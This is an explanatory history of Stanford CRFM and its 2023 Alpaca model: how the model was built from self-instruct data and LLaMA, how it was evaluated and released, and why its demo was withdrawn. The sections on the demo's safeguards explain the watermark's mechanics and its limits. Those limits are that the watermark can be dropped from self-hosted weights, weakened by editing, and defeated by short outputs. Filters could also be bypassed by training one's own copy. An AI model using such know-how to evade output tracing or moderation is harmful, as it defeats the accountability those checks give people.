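# Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the 2023 release and withdrawal of Alpaca

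## The center, its faculty and the models available before Alpaca (2021 to February 2023)

Alpaca is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words come next. A group at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) announced it in March 2023, after spending less than $600 to train a small Meta model to follow instructions. The group also opened a public demo, which it closed about a week later. People still discuss the episode because it showed how cheaply a university group could imitate a commercial model, and because the data and code stayed online for anyone to reuse after the demo closed.

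### The Center for Research on Foundation Models

Stanford launched CRFM in August 2021 within its interdisciplinary Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which dates from 2019. The center uses "foundation model" to mean a model that is trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks. OpenAI's text-writing model GPT-3 was the obvious example at the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the center started with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments and with the computer scientist Percy Liang as director. More than 100 Stanford scholars had already produced a 200-page report for the center, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021).

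HAI founded the center in response to limited access to foundation models. Training them took engineers and computing power that were mostly in industry, and developers often withheld even the data and code that an outsider would need to repeat the work. HAI wanted the center to build open tools so that more people could criticize and improve the models. It also wanted to influence how developers behave. John Etchemendy, then one of HAI's directors, said the center would work with the wider AI community "in establishing professional norms for their use". Two months later, *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) called open discourse necessary for forging the right norms.

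Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) counted more than 300 students, faculty and postdocs "working on relevant research projects" at CRFM by its first anniversary. That is a loose standard. CRFM had also hired its first few engineers. At this point it looks more like a network with weekly meetings and a small staff than a laboratory run by one person.

### Who leads it, and in what capacity

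Liang directs the center. He received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2011. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang* page lists his current interests as making language models more accessible through open source and easier to understand through rigorous benchmarking. According to the speaker's note for his talk *Marin* (2026), he coined the term "foundation models", is a full professor, and co-founded two companies, Together AI and Simile AI.

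The center also had a society lead, Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the founding report. Stanford RegLab's *Rishi Bommasani* page says he held the title while he was a doctoral student, with Liang as one of his two advisers. He studies the social impact and governance of foundation models. A press item on Stanford HAI's *Rishi Bommasani* page suggests he still used the title in October 2024, and the page now lists him as a senior research scholar at HAI.

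Professors without a title at the center also shaped its research. They run their own groups, and CRFM gives them collaborators and some engineering help. Tatsunori Hashimoto matters most here. He is listed last of the eight names on the announcement by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), *Alpaca*, after five students, Carlos Guestrin and Liang. In computer science, the last name is usually that of the professor who supervised the work, but the announcement does not list the three professors' individual contributions.

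Hashimoto is an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford and a member of its statistical machine learning and natural language processing groups. He earned his doctorate at MIT under Tommi Jaakkola and David Gifford, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto* page, and has won best paper awards at ICML, a machine learning conference, and CHI, a conference on how people use computers. On his Stanford HAI page, he describes using statistical tools to make machine learning more robust and trustworthy, focusing on worst-case performance. A model with a good average score can still fail badly on certain inputs or for certain people.

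According to his 2024 biography for the *Office Hours* of ICLR, another machine learning conference, his group's topics include instruction-following models, benchmarks for safety and capability, and differentially private fine-tuning, which adapts a model while limiting what it can reveal about any one person in the data. The biography came out after Alpaca, so the mention of instruction-following may partly reflect that work.

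Hashimoto's HAI, Knight Institute and ICLR biographies list no office at CRFM, and it would be wrong to call him a head of the center. His documented ties are those of a participating professor. He co-wrote the 2021 report, but so did many others, so this proves little by itself. The grant that HAI gave in August 2022 for work on foundation models is stronger evidence. Liang led it, and Hashimoto was one of thirteen co-investigators.

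Guestrin, a professor of computer science and senior fellow at HAI, was not on that grant. He led a different project in the same round, on algorithms that estimate patients' risks in type 1 diabetes, epilepsy and opioid overdose.

In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, kept the HAI name and put the computer scientist James Landay in charge. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) mentions a center for foundation models among those HAI runs and announces no change to it. In late November 2026 Stanford HAI's *Centers & Labs* page still listed CRFM under Liang's name. Liang was missing from its *People of HAI* list that month, although HAI had counted him among its senior fellows a year earlier. It seems more likely that the list was incomplete than that he had left.

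One large project did move. Marin, an effort to build foundation models entirely in the open, joined the nonprofit Open Athena in 2025. It was the third of CRFM's big continuing initiatives in Stanford HAI's 2024-25 annual report. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin's full-time staff at Open Athena has grown from one to ten.

### The 2022 proposal on release norms

Ten months before Alpaca, the center made its most concrete attempt to develop the norms it had promised. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) began *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* by describing how differently developers released their models. Meta, the volunteer collective EleutherAI and the BigScience project favored broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public access only through an API, a paid connection that sends text to the company's servers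 and returns the model's reply. Microsoft gave API access to a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models.

The four authors (the other two were Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich) objected to each developer deciding alone, but did not say which approach was best. A single careless release of a powerful model could hurt many people who had no say in it. And because nobody knew how severe the risks were, developers who kept to themselves would each have to rediscover the same harms. Commercial pressure made this worse by rewarding speed over investment in safety.

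Liang and colleagues also broke release into four questions, rather than treating it as a yes-or-no choice: what to release, to whom, when and how. Some assets let people use an existing model, such as an API or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Others, such as a paper, training code, data or computing time, help people build their own. A sufficiently detailed paper could amount to releasing the model itself, at least for someone with large resources, but in practice, they thought, a paper alone was not enough to reproduce a foundation model. Access would begin with trusted colleagues, then extend to people who applied and won the developer's approval, and then to the general public. Each stage would depend on conditions such as safety tests and time for analysis. The developer would continue to maintain the release, taking reports of failures much as software makers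 take bug reports.

The institution they proposed was a foundation models review board, with members from universities, companies and civil society. It would work like this:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research on them it considers most urgent.
2. An outside researcher sends in a short proposal of two or three pages, with the goals, the kind of access needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks.
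3. At least three board members review it, one of them the developer. They weigh its scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement, and can put questions to the researcher.
4. The board's chairs recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal.
5. The developer makes the final decision and, if the answer is yes, hands over the assets.

Norms would then grow out of the accumulated decisions, case by case, rather than from a code that somebody wrote in advance.

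The board is weak by design, since a developer could overrule it and the only penalty would be that other people could see it had done so. Liang and colleagues expected that discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind, and they listed reasons for companies to join: advice, help from outside researchers, and shared responsibility for release standards. Those are mild inducements for a company with a product to protect. Liang and colleagues conceded that the design would need experimentation and that its success would depend on details they had not settled.

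The proposal also had a narrower scope than its title suggests, because it used "release" to mean access for researchers. It excluded letting users try a model to collect feedback and selling a model in a product, so a public demo like Alpaca's would have fallen outside the board's remit. The procedure had no step for a group that wanted to publish its altered version of somebody else's model. In February 2023 the field still had no standards body for release, and developers still made their own release decisions.

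### Base models, weights and instruction tuning

A language model begins as a base model. Its developers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust it until it gets good at predicting the next word. It absorbs a great deal about language and the world this way, but all it does is continue text. Given the line "Write a polite email declining a meeting", a base model may produce the email, or it may produce four more writing exercises, because lines like that often appear in lists of exercises in its training text. Meta advised users of its base models to phrase a prompt so that the desired answer is its natural continuation, advice the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in March 2023. Phrasing prompts this way works, but it takes practice.

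A model's weights contain everything it has learned, and the smallest model covered here has about seven billion of them. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, train it further or remove behavior that its developers added, and the developers cannot take the weights back. A customer with API access can do none of these things, and the company can end that access at any time.

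Instruction tuning turns a base model into something closer to an assistant. Developers collect instructions, pair each with a good response, and continue training the model on these pairs. The model is still learning to predict words, but each example is now a request followed by a useful answer. After enough examples, it answers requests it has never seen. This stage needs far less data and computing power than the original training.

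The expensive part of training a model to follow instructions is collecting pairs of instructions and responses. For GPT-3, OpenAI had labelers write demonstrations of good behavior and rank the model's outputs, then trained the model on both. Few university groups could pay for that on a large scale.

### Closed assistants and Meta's LLaMA

At the start of 2023, the best instruction-following models belonged to companies that did not release the weights. Taori and colleagues named ChatGPT, Claude, Bing Chat and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family. All of them could make false statements, repeat social stereotypes and produce toxic language. The Stanford group argued that academics could do little about these problems because no easily accessible model came close to text-davinci-003 in ability. Researchers could pay to send text-davinci-003 questions and study its answers,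 but they could not change its training data and retrain it to find out where a fault came from. Other groups were already working on open alternatives, including OpenChatKit and Open Assistant, but these still lagged in quality.

Meta supplied half of the missing material on February 24, 2023, when it announced LLaMA, a family of base models in four sizes from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It had trained them on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. For a university, this result mattered more than the record-setting larger models, because an academic budget can cover retraining a small model.

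Meta published the code for running LLaMA under an open-source license, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta considered applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, and the license for the weights ruled out commercial use. This was close to the middle ring of the 2022 proposal, except that Meta alone judged the applications.

The arrangement held for a week. On March 3 someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, a file that users pass directly between their own computers, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. On March 6 Meta demanded that the model-hosting site Hugging Face remove copies, and the site complied. Later that month, at Meta's request, GitHub took down a repository with a script for downloading the weights. Such demands can remove copies from hosting sites but not from private computers.

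By early March, practically anyone with some technical skill could obtain LLaMA, with or without Meta's approval. The license still banned commercial use, and any group that wanted to publish work built on the model had to respect that ban. LLaMA was also a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Willison's open questions about it included how difficult and expensive it would be to add that training.

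## How Alpaca was built and tested

Ten days after the leak, the Stanford group showed how little it took to make LLaMA follow instructions. They paid for access to text-davinci-003 and had it write thousands of instructions and responses, instead of hiring people to write them. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Hashimoto called the dataset "just a combination of known ideas". Most of those ideas came from a paper published three months earlier.

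### Self-instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed that a language model could write most of its own training material. They and their labmates wrote 175 "seed" tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. They then put the base version of GPT-3 through four steps, over and over:

1. A program picked eight tasks at random, six from the human-written set and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
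2. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and everything else.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an output for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to fit. In the other order it favored one answer, for instance by producing only grammatical sentences for a task about spotting bad grammar.
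4. The program threw out malformed examples and any instruction that closely resembled an earlier one.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, many of them flawed. One author checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the records were correct in every part.

Training GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which was tuned on human-written demonstrations, scored 40.8. The benchmark measures word overlap with a reference answer, and base GPT-3 tended to ramble on past the answer, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer and stop. Wang and colleagues also tried a variant close to Alpaca. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs, and GPT-3 trained on the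 new version did 10% better with human raters.

### Generating 52,002 records

Taori and colleagues reused the 175 seed tasks and simplified most of the rest of the process. The project's README, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists the changes. They replaced base GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, stopped handling classification tasks separately, and generated one example per instruction instead of two or three. They also wrote a new prompt that requested tasks in batches of 20, which cut the cost significantly.

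Simon Willison printed that prompt in *Stanford Alpaca, and the Acceleration of on-Device Large Language Model Development*. The prompt's rules for the 20 tasks include varying the verbs, mixing questions with commands, keeping answers under 100 words, and avoiding anything a text model cannot do, such as drawing a picture or setting an alarm. Three seed tasks follow as examples, which in Willison's sample are explaining the idiom "black sheep", writing a haiku about summer and recommending a movie. The prompt ends at "4. Instruction:", and text-davinci-003 continued the list.

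The generation code, on the project's GitHub account, tatsu-lab, drew the three examples only from the human-written seeds. It cut off each reply when the number 20 came up, so a request could yield at most 16 new tasks. The code then discarded instructions of three words or fewer, those of more than 150 words, and those with words like "image", "map" or "video". It also dropped instructions that began with "Write a program", because text-davinci-003 kept adding that phrase to existing tasks.

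The last filter removed near-duplicates with a score called ROUGE-L. The program finds the longest sequence of words that two instructions share in the same order, divides its length by the length of each instruction, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. "Describe the life cycle of a frog" and "Describe the life cycle of a butterfly" share six of their seven words, which gives 0.86. The cutoff was 0.7, so the filter would keep only one of them.

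These content filters all applied to the instruction, and no step checked whether the answer was correct. The group admitted in its datasheet that some instructions might have no good answer. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which accompanies a later, cleaned version of the data, gives an example of a made-up answer in the original. The instruction was to summarize an article, but the input was only a BBC web address, and text-davinci-003 invented a summary about protests in Belarus.

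### From a record to the training objective

Another record appears in the Alan Turing Institute's *Generating the prompts for experiments*, a tutorial that uses the Alpaca data:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction (paraphrased) | Contrast the given word with a pair of words that sound alike but mean different things. |
| Input | Light |
| Output | Bright and Dim. |

The answer is wrong, since "bright" and "dim" sound nothing alike. The group's code turned each record into training text using a fixed template. The template opens with a sentence explaining that an instruction and some context follow, then gives the instruction and the input under their own headings, and ends with an empty heading for the response. About 60% of the records have no input, so the code used a template without that part for them. The prompt, *x*, is everything up to the response heading, and the target,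 *y*, is the answer followed by an end-of-text marker.

Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's roughly seven billion weights and yₜ for the token at position *t* in the reference answer. p_θ(yₜ | …) is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. The minus sign reverses this, so less probable tokens add more to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 90% adds 0.11, and one assigned 1% adds 4.6.

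Suppose "Bright and Dim." makes five tokens, counting the end marker, and LLaMA at first gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The loss is then 1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30 + 0.11 + 0.11, or about 4.8. Each update shifts the weights a little to raise probabilities like these. The training code from tatsu-lab leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so Alpaca learned to answer instructions rather than write them.

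The training loss falls whenever Alpaca gets better at predicting the words text-davinci-003 wrote, even when those words are wrong.

The README gives these settings for the two sizes of LLaMA that the group trained:

| Setting | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Records per update (batch size) | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 3 | 5 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 512 |
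| Weight decay | 0 | 0 |

For the 7B model this comes to about 1,200 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose to its full value over the first 3% of them and then declined gradually. The group did not use weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights toward zero, although the launch-day README had listed it as 1. The group updated all of the model's weights, which by its estimate takes about 112 gigabytes of memory. The Nvidia A100 processors it used have 80 gigabytes each, so the code split the model across several of them.

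### What the $600 covered

Generating the data cost less than $500, or just under one cent per record. Training the 7B model took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100, or at most about $4.20 per processor-hour.

The published costs of Alpaca's data and self-instruct's are not far apart, although the README describes Alpaca's as much cheaper. Wang and colleagues paid OpenAI about $600 to generate the self-instruct data and got more examples. They paid another $338 to fine-tune GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI did not disclose which weights it had changed. The Stanford group ran its own training and had the finished weights, which was probably worth more to a university lab than the savings.

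The $600 excludes the larger model, the evaluation, the cost of hosting a demo, and the time of five doctoral students and three professors. The project took a little under two months, according to The Stanford Daily. The seed tasks were free because Wang's team had already written them.

Above all, it leaves out LLaMA. At 512 tokens per record, three passes over Alpaca's data come to at most 80 million tokens. Meta had trained LLaMA on about a trillion, more than 10,000 times as many. Hashimoto told the paper that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, so the base model was "still a key bottleneck", and that he did not expect the work to change the balance between AI companies. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford and former head of research at Hugging Face, said that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA came out and that somebody was bound to instruction-tune it first. That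 fits with Hashimoto's view, since the method was already available and people had been waiting for a base model good enough to use it on.

### Ninety wins to 89

The five students tested Alpaca against text-davinci-003 on a set of instructions that Wang and colleagues had written for self-instruct, covering uses such as email, social media and productivity tools. The students picked the better answer from each pair without knowing which model had written it. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that they were "quite surprised" by this, given how small Alpaca was.

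It's a tie, and a fairly blurry one. Alpaca's win rate is 90/179, or 50.3%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

0.503 ± 1.96 × √(0.503 × 0.497 / 179) = 0.503 ± 0.073,

or roughly 43% to 58%. The result therefore rules out a large gap in the raters' preferences, but it cannot distinguish a true tie from a moderate lead for either model. If people in fact preferred text-davinci-003 in 55% of cases, a score like this would not be unusual. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would have taken more than 1,000 decided comparisons.

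The test set contains 252 instructions, which leaves 73 without a reported winner. The announcement does not give the reason, but they may have been ties, or the students may not have judged them.

The interval accounts only for random variation, and the test had other weaknesses. The raters had built one of the two models. Blinding helps with that, but five people from one research group may also share preferences that other users don't have. These answers are also hard to grade consistently. *Self-Instruct* reports only moderate agreement between two of its authors who graded answers to the same instructions on a four-level scale, even though they had agreed on standards beforehand (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Taori and colleagues did not report how closely their own raters agreed.

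The same team wrote the test instructions and the seed tasks used to generate all of Alpaca's training data. The two sets are clearly different, with only one instruction in common, but a test from an unrelated source would have been more demanding. Each test item was a single request and a single answer, so the test didn't measure how Alpaca handled longer conversations. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* acknowledges that the group trained only one model of each size, so nobody knew how much the results would vary between training runs.

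At launch, the group opened its announcement by saying without qualification that Alpaca "behaves similarly" to text-davinci-003. The group later toned this down by limiting the claim to a "preliminary evaluation of single-turn instruction following", adding the word "qualitatively", and acknowledging that the evaluation may be limited in scale and diversity.

### The errors that the group published

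Taori and colleagues also published some of Alpaca's failures. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, it answered Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city. According to the announcement, Dodoma had replaced it as the capital in 1974. Alpaca also wrote fluent misinformation about random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The group warned of toxic language and stereotypes, and said hallucination seemed to be a common failure "even compared to text-davinci-003".

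If Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 and still won 90 comparisons to its 89, then either the test instructions rarely depended on facts, or the raters gave factual errors little weight, or both.

The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open source models* reports a theory from John Schulman of OpenAI about why imitation might make hallucination worse. If a training record gives the title of the Han Solo spin-off movie, a model that picked up the title in its original training learns to state information it already has. A model that didn't may memorize this one answer, or it may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has the information. Text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's data without accounting for what LLaMA 7B had already learned, so the danger seems real. But the Stanford group did not test this theory.

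### The Berkeley test of imitation

In May 2023 a group at Berkeley examined the approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained their own imitations of ChatGPT, starting from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and from LLaMA 7B and 13B. For broad imitation they collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT, and varied the amount of data up to 150 million tokens. For narrow imitation they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

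Then they compared two ways of judging the results. About 70 crowd workers saw answers to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. (That figure counts ties in the imitation's favor, so it isn't comparable with Alpaca's 50.3%.) Gudibande and colleagues were impressed at first too. The benchmarks gave a very different picture, as these scores on Natural Questions show:

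| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made the models worse at answering factual questions, while narrow imitation closed much of the gap with ChatGPT on the one task it covered. Broad imitation brought no improvement on tests of general knowledge and programming, even with more data, but using a larger base model did improve results.

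The crowd workers had apparently responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time. Two separate answers from ChatGPT matched in their use of lists only 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. The imitations also learned to decline offensive requests as ChatGPT does and produced less toxic text, so the style had some value. But a rater without expert knowledge or much time could easily mistake a confident, tidy answer for a correct one.

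Gudibande and colleagues tested other models, not Alpaca itself. Those models imitated ChatGPT and learned from real conversations instead of generated tasks. ChatGPT's benchmark scores may also have been too high, if OpenAI's training data included the test questions. The researchers tried only plain supervised training on fairly simple datasets, so a cleverer method might have done better. Still, one of their base models was LLaMA 7B, the same as Alpaca's, the training method was essentially the same, and the main result agrees with what Hashimoto had said in April about the bottleneck.

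Only the instruction-following part of Alpaca's claim holds up. For under $600, a group with a good base model could train it to answer everyday, single-turn requests in a form that people liked about as well as text-davinci-003's. The Stanford group never measured whether Alpaca matched text-davinci-003 in knowledge, programming or problem solving, and the Berkeley results make it unlikely that it did. In a 2023 model with seven billion weights, those abilities depended mainly on how Meta had trained LLaMA, the base model.

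## The release decision, the public demo and its withdrawal (March 2023)

On Monday, March 13, 2023, at 8:15 a.m. Pacific time, the Stanford group saved its finished announcement to an online repository. Taori and colleagues listed four things as available from that day: the demo, the 52,000 training records, the code that generated them, and the training settings. They held back the weights because they wanted guidance from Meta first, and had asked it about both the 7B model and versions built on larger LLaMA models. They also planned to hold back the training code until Hugging Face's software officially supported LLaMA, but they published it before then, with instructions for installing an unofficial version.

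The original title called Alpaca "open-source". The group later changed this to "replicable", and also revised its complaint that academics had no good "open-source model" to say that they had no "easily accessible" one. The new wording is more accurate because open-source licenses normally allow commercial use, which both LLaMA's license and the group's own rules forbade.

### The argument for release

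Taori and colleagues began by saying that a standard model, dataset and code would let researchers run controlled experiments. They expected this to lead to better methods for fixing such models.

The group then considered the harm that publishing the recipe could do. It would reveal that a capable model was cheap to make, which would help bad actors as well as researchers. But this might also prompt a quick defensive response, especially from academics who could now do deeper safety research. The group judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but offered no evidence about how fast defenders would respond. It also described no outside review of the decision, although Liang had co-written the 2022 proposal that objected to developers deciding alone.

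Finally, the Stanford team argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and training code would add "minimal further risk" because the recipe was so simple.

Holding back the weights delayed a competent engineer by three days at most. Code for reproducing Alpaca, *Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition)* (2023), was online by 5:50 p.m. on launch day. By March 16 the cloud company Replicate had trained its own copy and published instructions, according to Willison's *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* (2023). Training took a few hours on one or more rented A100 processors. The lack of weights was a bigger obstacle for people who could run a finished model but not train one.

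The case for the data is weaker. Generating the data had cost up to $500 and training up to $100, so publishing the file saved anyone copying Alpaca most of the expense. It also let them get the 52,000 records without an OpenAI account, which OpenAI could close. This would hardly matter to a well-funded group, but it might to a hobbyist. The speed at which copies appeared doesn't show how much the file helped, because it was already public by then.

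The reasoning also assumes that the recipe is already public, which makes each further item seem to add almost no risk. But the group was deciding on the whole package at once, so the case for release depends mostly on whether publishing the recipe was justified. The group had a decent argument for publishing it but didn't spell it out: the main new information in Alpaca's recipe was that self-instruct worked on LLaMA, and if Kiela was right about the race, another team would soon have shown that anyway.

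### Three reasons against commercial use

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research and gave three reasons:

1. LLaMA's license was non-commercial, and a model built from LLaMA inherited that condition.
2. Text-davinci-003 had written the training data, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using it to develop competing models.
3. The group had not designed adequate safety measures, so Alpaca was not ready for general use.

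The second reason raised an unsettled legal question. On launch day, *Stanford Alpaca, and the Acceleration of on-Device Large Language Model Development* quoted OpenAI's ban as covering "foundation models or other large scale models that compete with OpenAI". By April 2, The Stanford Daily was quoting a broader version covering any competing model developed with "output from the Services". The newspaper also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, who said that restricting the commercial use of such imitations was "a legal prospect that's never been tested".

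The third reason is in some tension with the demo. The launch announcement offered the demo "for everyone to try out Alpaca", which is fairly close to general use, even though it was free. The group had not trained the model to be safe and harmless, as it acknowledged in its README, so it relied on safeguards around the model.

The data's licensing was also inconsistent, which left it unclear what companies could do with the data. An early copy of Stanford's README, from after the demo closed, displays only an Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. The later copy on Ecosyste.ms puts the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons license allowing sharing and adaptation with credit, but only for non-commercial purposes. The model card by the Stanford Hashimoto Group lists both code and data under Apache 2.0, but also forbids any use that competes with OpenAI's API.

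### The content filter and the watermark

The demo had a content filter, a watermark and terms of use. The terms allowed only non-commercial uses that complied with LLaMA's license. The filter was OpenAI's moderation service, a separate model that checks text for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. The Stanford group used it to block whatever OpenAI's usage policies defined as harmful. This kind of filter doesn't check facts, so even if it worked perfectly, it would let through a wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania.

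The watermark was meant to let other people recognize Alpaca's text after it had left the demo. The method came from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a group at the University of Maryland. It hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
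2. The software turns the previous token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. In the simplest setting each gets half.
4. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token.

The split looks random to a reader, but the same previous token always produces the same split, so anyone who knows the procedure can recreate it.

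Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered banning red tokens altogether, but some words have no good substitute. After "Barack" the next word is almost always "Obama", and a ban would rule it out whenever it landed on the red list. The bonus avoids this problem. A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely as groups, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to 88%. But if one red word has a 99% chance of coming next, and the remaining 1% is split evenly between green and red tokens, that word's chance falls only to about 96%. The watermark therefore mostly affects word choice where the model has several good options.

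A detector doesn't need the language model. It recreates the lists for a piece of text, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. A person who has never heard of the lists should hit green about half the time when γ is ½. In 100 tokens that means about 50. Suppose the detector finds 70:

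z = (70 − 50) / √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 20 / 5 = 4.

The text scores four standard deviations above what chance would produce. Ordinary text would score higher than 4 only about three times in 100,000, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 4 as a threshold for calling a text machine-written.

They tested the method on OPT-1.3B, an openly available Meta model, using a bonus of 2 and about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. On average, 159.5 tokens per passage were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating human text from memory. Light editing doesn't remove the mark. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens of a fully green 1,000-token text in the way that most weakens the mark, z is still about 6.3.

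Length was a bigger problem for Alpaca, which tended to give short answers. If the green and red lists are the same size, a text made entirely of green tokens has a z equal to the square root of its length, so a text of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach the detection threshold of 4. At the 80% green rate in the OPT test, a text needs about 45 tokens to reach it. A one-line falsehood from the demo would have been almost impossible to trace. Taori and colleagues said only that others could detect the watermark "with some probability", and their announcement didn't give the settings they used.

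Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the watermark for proprietary models, where the company runs the software that picks each token. The watermark is part of that software and doesn't change the weights, so anyone with their own copy of the model can leave it out, along with the moderation filter. Taori and colleagues admitted that people could get around their safeguards once the group released the weights "or if users train their own instruction-following models". The second condition was met almost at once, because the group had published the data and the settings the same morning. They still hoped the safeguards would set an example and help develop community norms, the center's aim in its 2022 proposal.

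### When the demo closed

The Stanford Daily dates the closure to March 21, "less than a week" after the release. These details conflict, because March 21 was eight days after the launch. The launch date is well established, since the announcement is timestamped March 13 and Willison was already writing about Alpaca that day.

The demo was down by March 21, and possibly a day or more earlier. At 7:14 a.m. GMT on March 22, or 12:14 a.m. in California, tangor (2023) posted *Stanford sends 'hallucinating' Alpaca AI model out to pasture* on the WebmasterWorld forum, quoting the opening of a report by the technology news site The Register that the demo was offline. The Register needed some time before that to write its story and get a comment from Stanford. "About a week" is a safe description, and March 21 is the best single date available. The newspaper probably miscounted the days, though it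 may have given the date when the news spread instead of the date when the demo closed.

### The official reasons and the headlines

In its statement, the group said it had opened the demo to share its research "in an accessible way" and felt it had mostly done so. It decided to take the demo down given "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The README called the demo "suspended until further notice", and a copy that Ecosyste.ms synced in May 2025 still included that line.

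The cost explanation is plausible. Training Alpaca took only 24 processor-hours. If the demo ran on the same hardware, a single A100 running continuously would use that much every day. The demo went viral, so it probably needed more than one processor, and it brought in no money. The group published neither the bill nor the number of visitors, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cost mattered.

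The claim that the demo achieved its goal deserves more skepticism. At launch, Taori and colleagues also wanted the demo to expose unexpected failures and guide later evaluation, and they asked visitors to flag bad answers. The closing statement covered only the easier goal of spreading the research and omitted what visitors had flagged and what the filters had missed.

It didn't mention hallucination either, but the press did. The Register put "hallucinating" in its headline, while the opening that tangor copied gave "safety and cost concerns" as the reason. Several other outlets picked up the story from there:

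- Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* blamed hallucinations in its headline, then conceded that there was "no word about exactly what went wrong".
- TechSpot went further. Jeffrey, in *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns*, attributed the word to Stanford in the headline and then quoted a statement that doesn't contain it. He took the remark about filters to be code for "the internet ruined our model". That would make sense for a chatbot that learns from its users, such as Microsoft's Tay in 2016, but Alpaca's published training method used a fixed dataset and no conversations with visitors.
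- Futurism was more careful, suggesting that Alpaca "might have been too good of an imitation" of ChatGPT. It acknowledged that the researchers hadn't given all the specifics, and filled the gap by imagining what ChatGPT's failures would look like in Alpaca.

AI Business' *That Was Fast* has the best claim to independent reporting, because the center sent the publication a statement directly. The article says the team took Alpaca down because it hallucinated so much, but the statement was the same one The Register had and mentioned only costs and filters. AI Business therefore confirmed the official reasons but added no evidence for its own explanation. It also reported that the group had blamed hallucination on Alpaca's small size, an explanation that isn't in the announcement.

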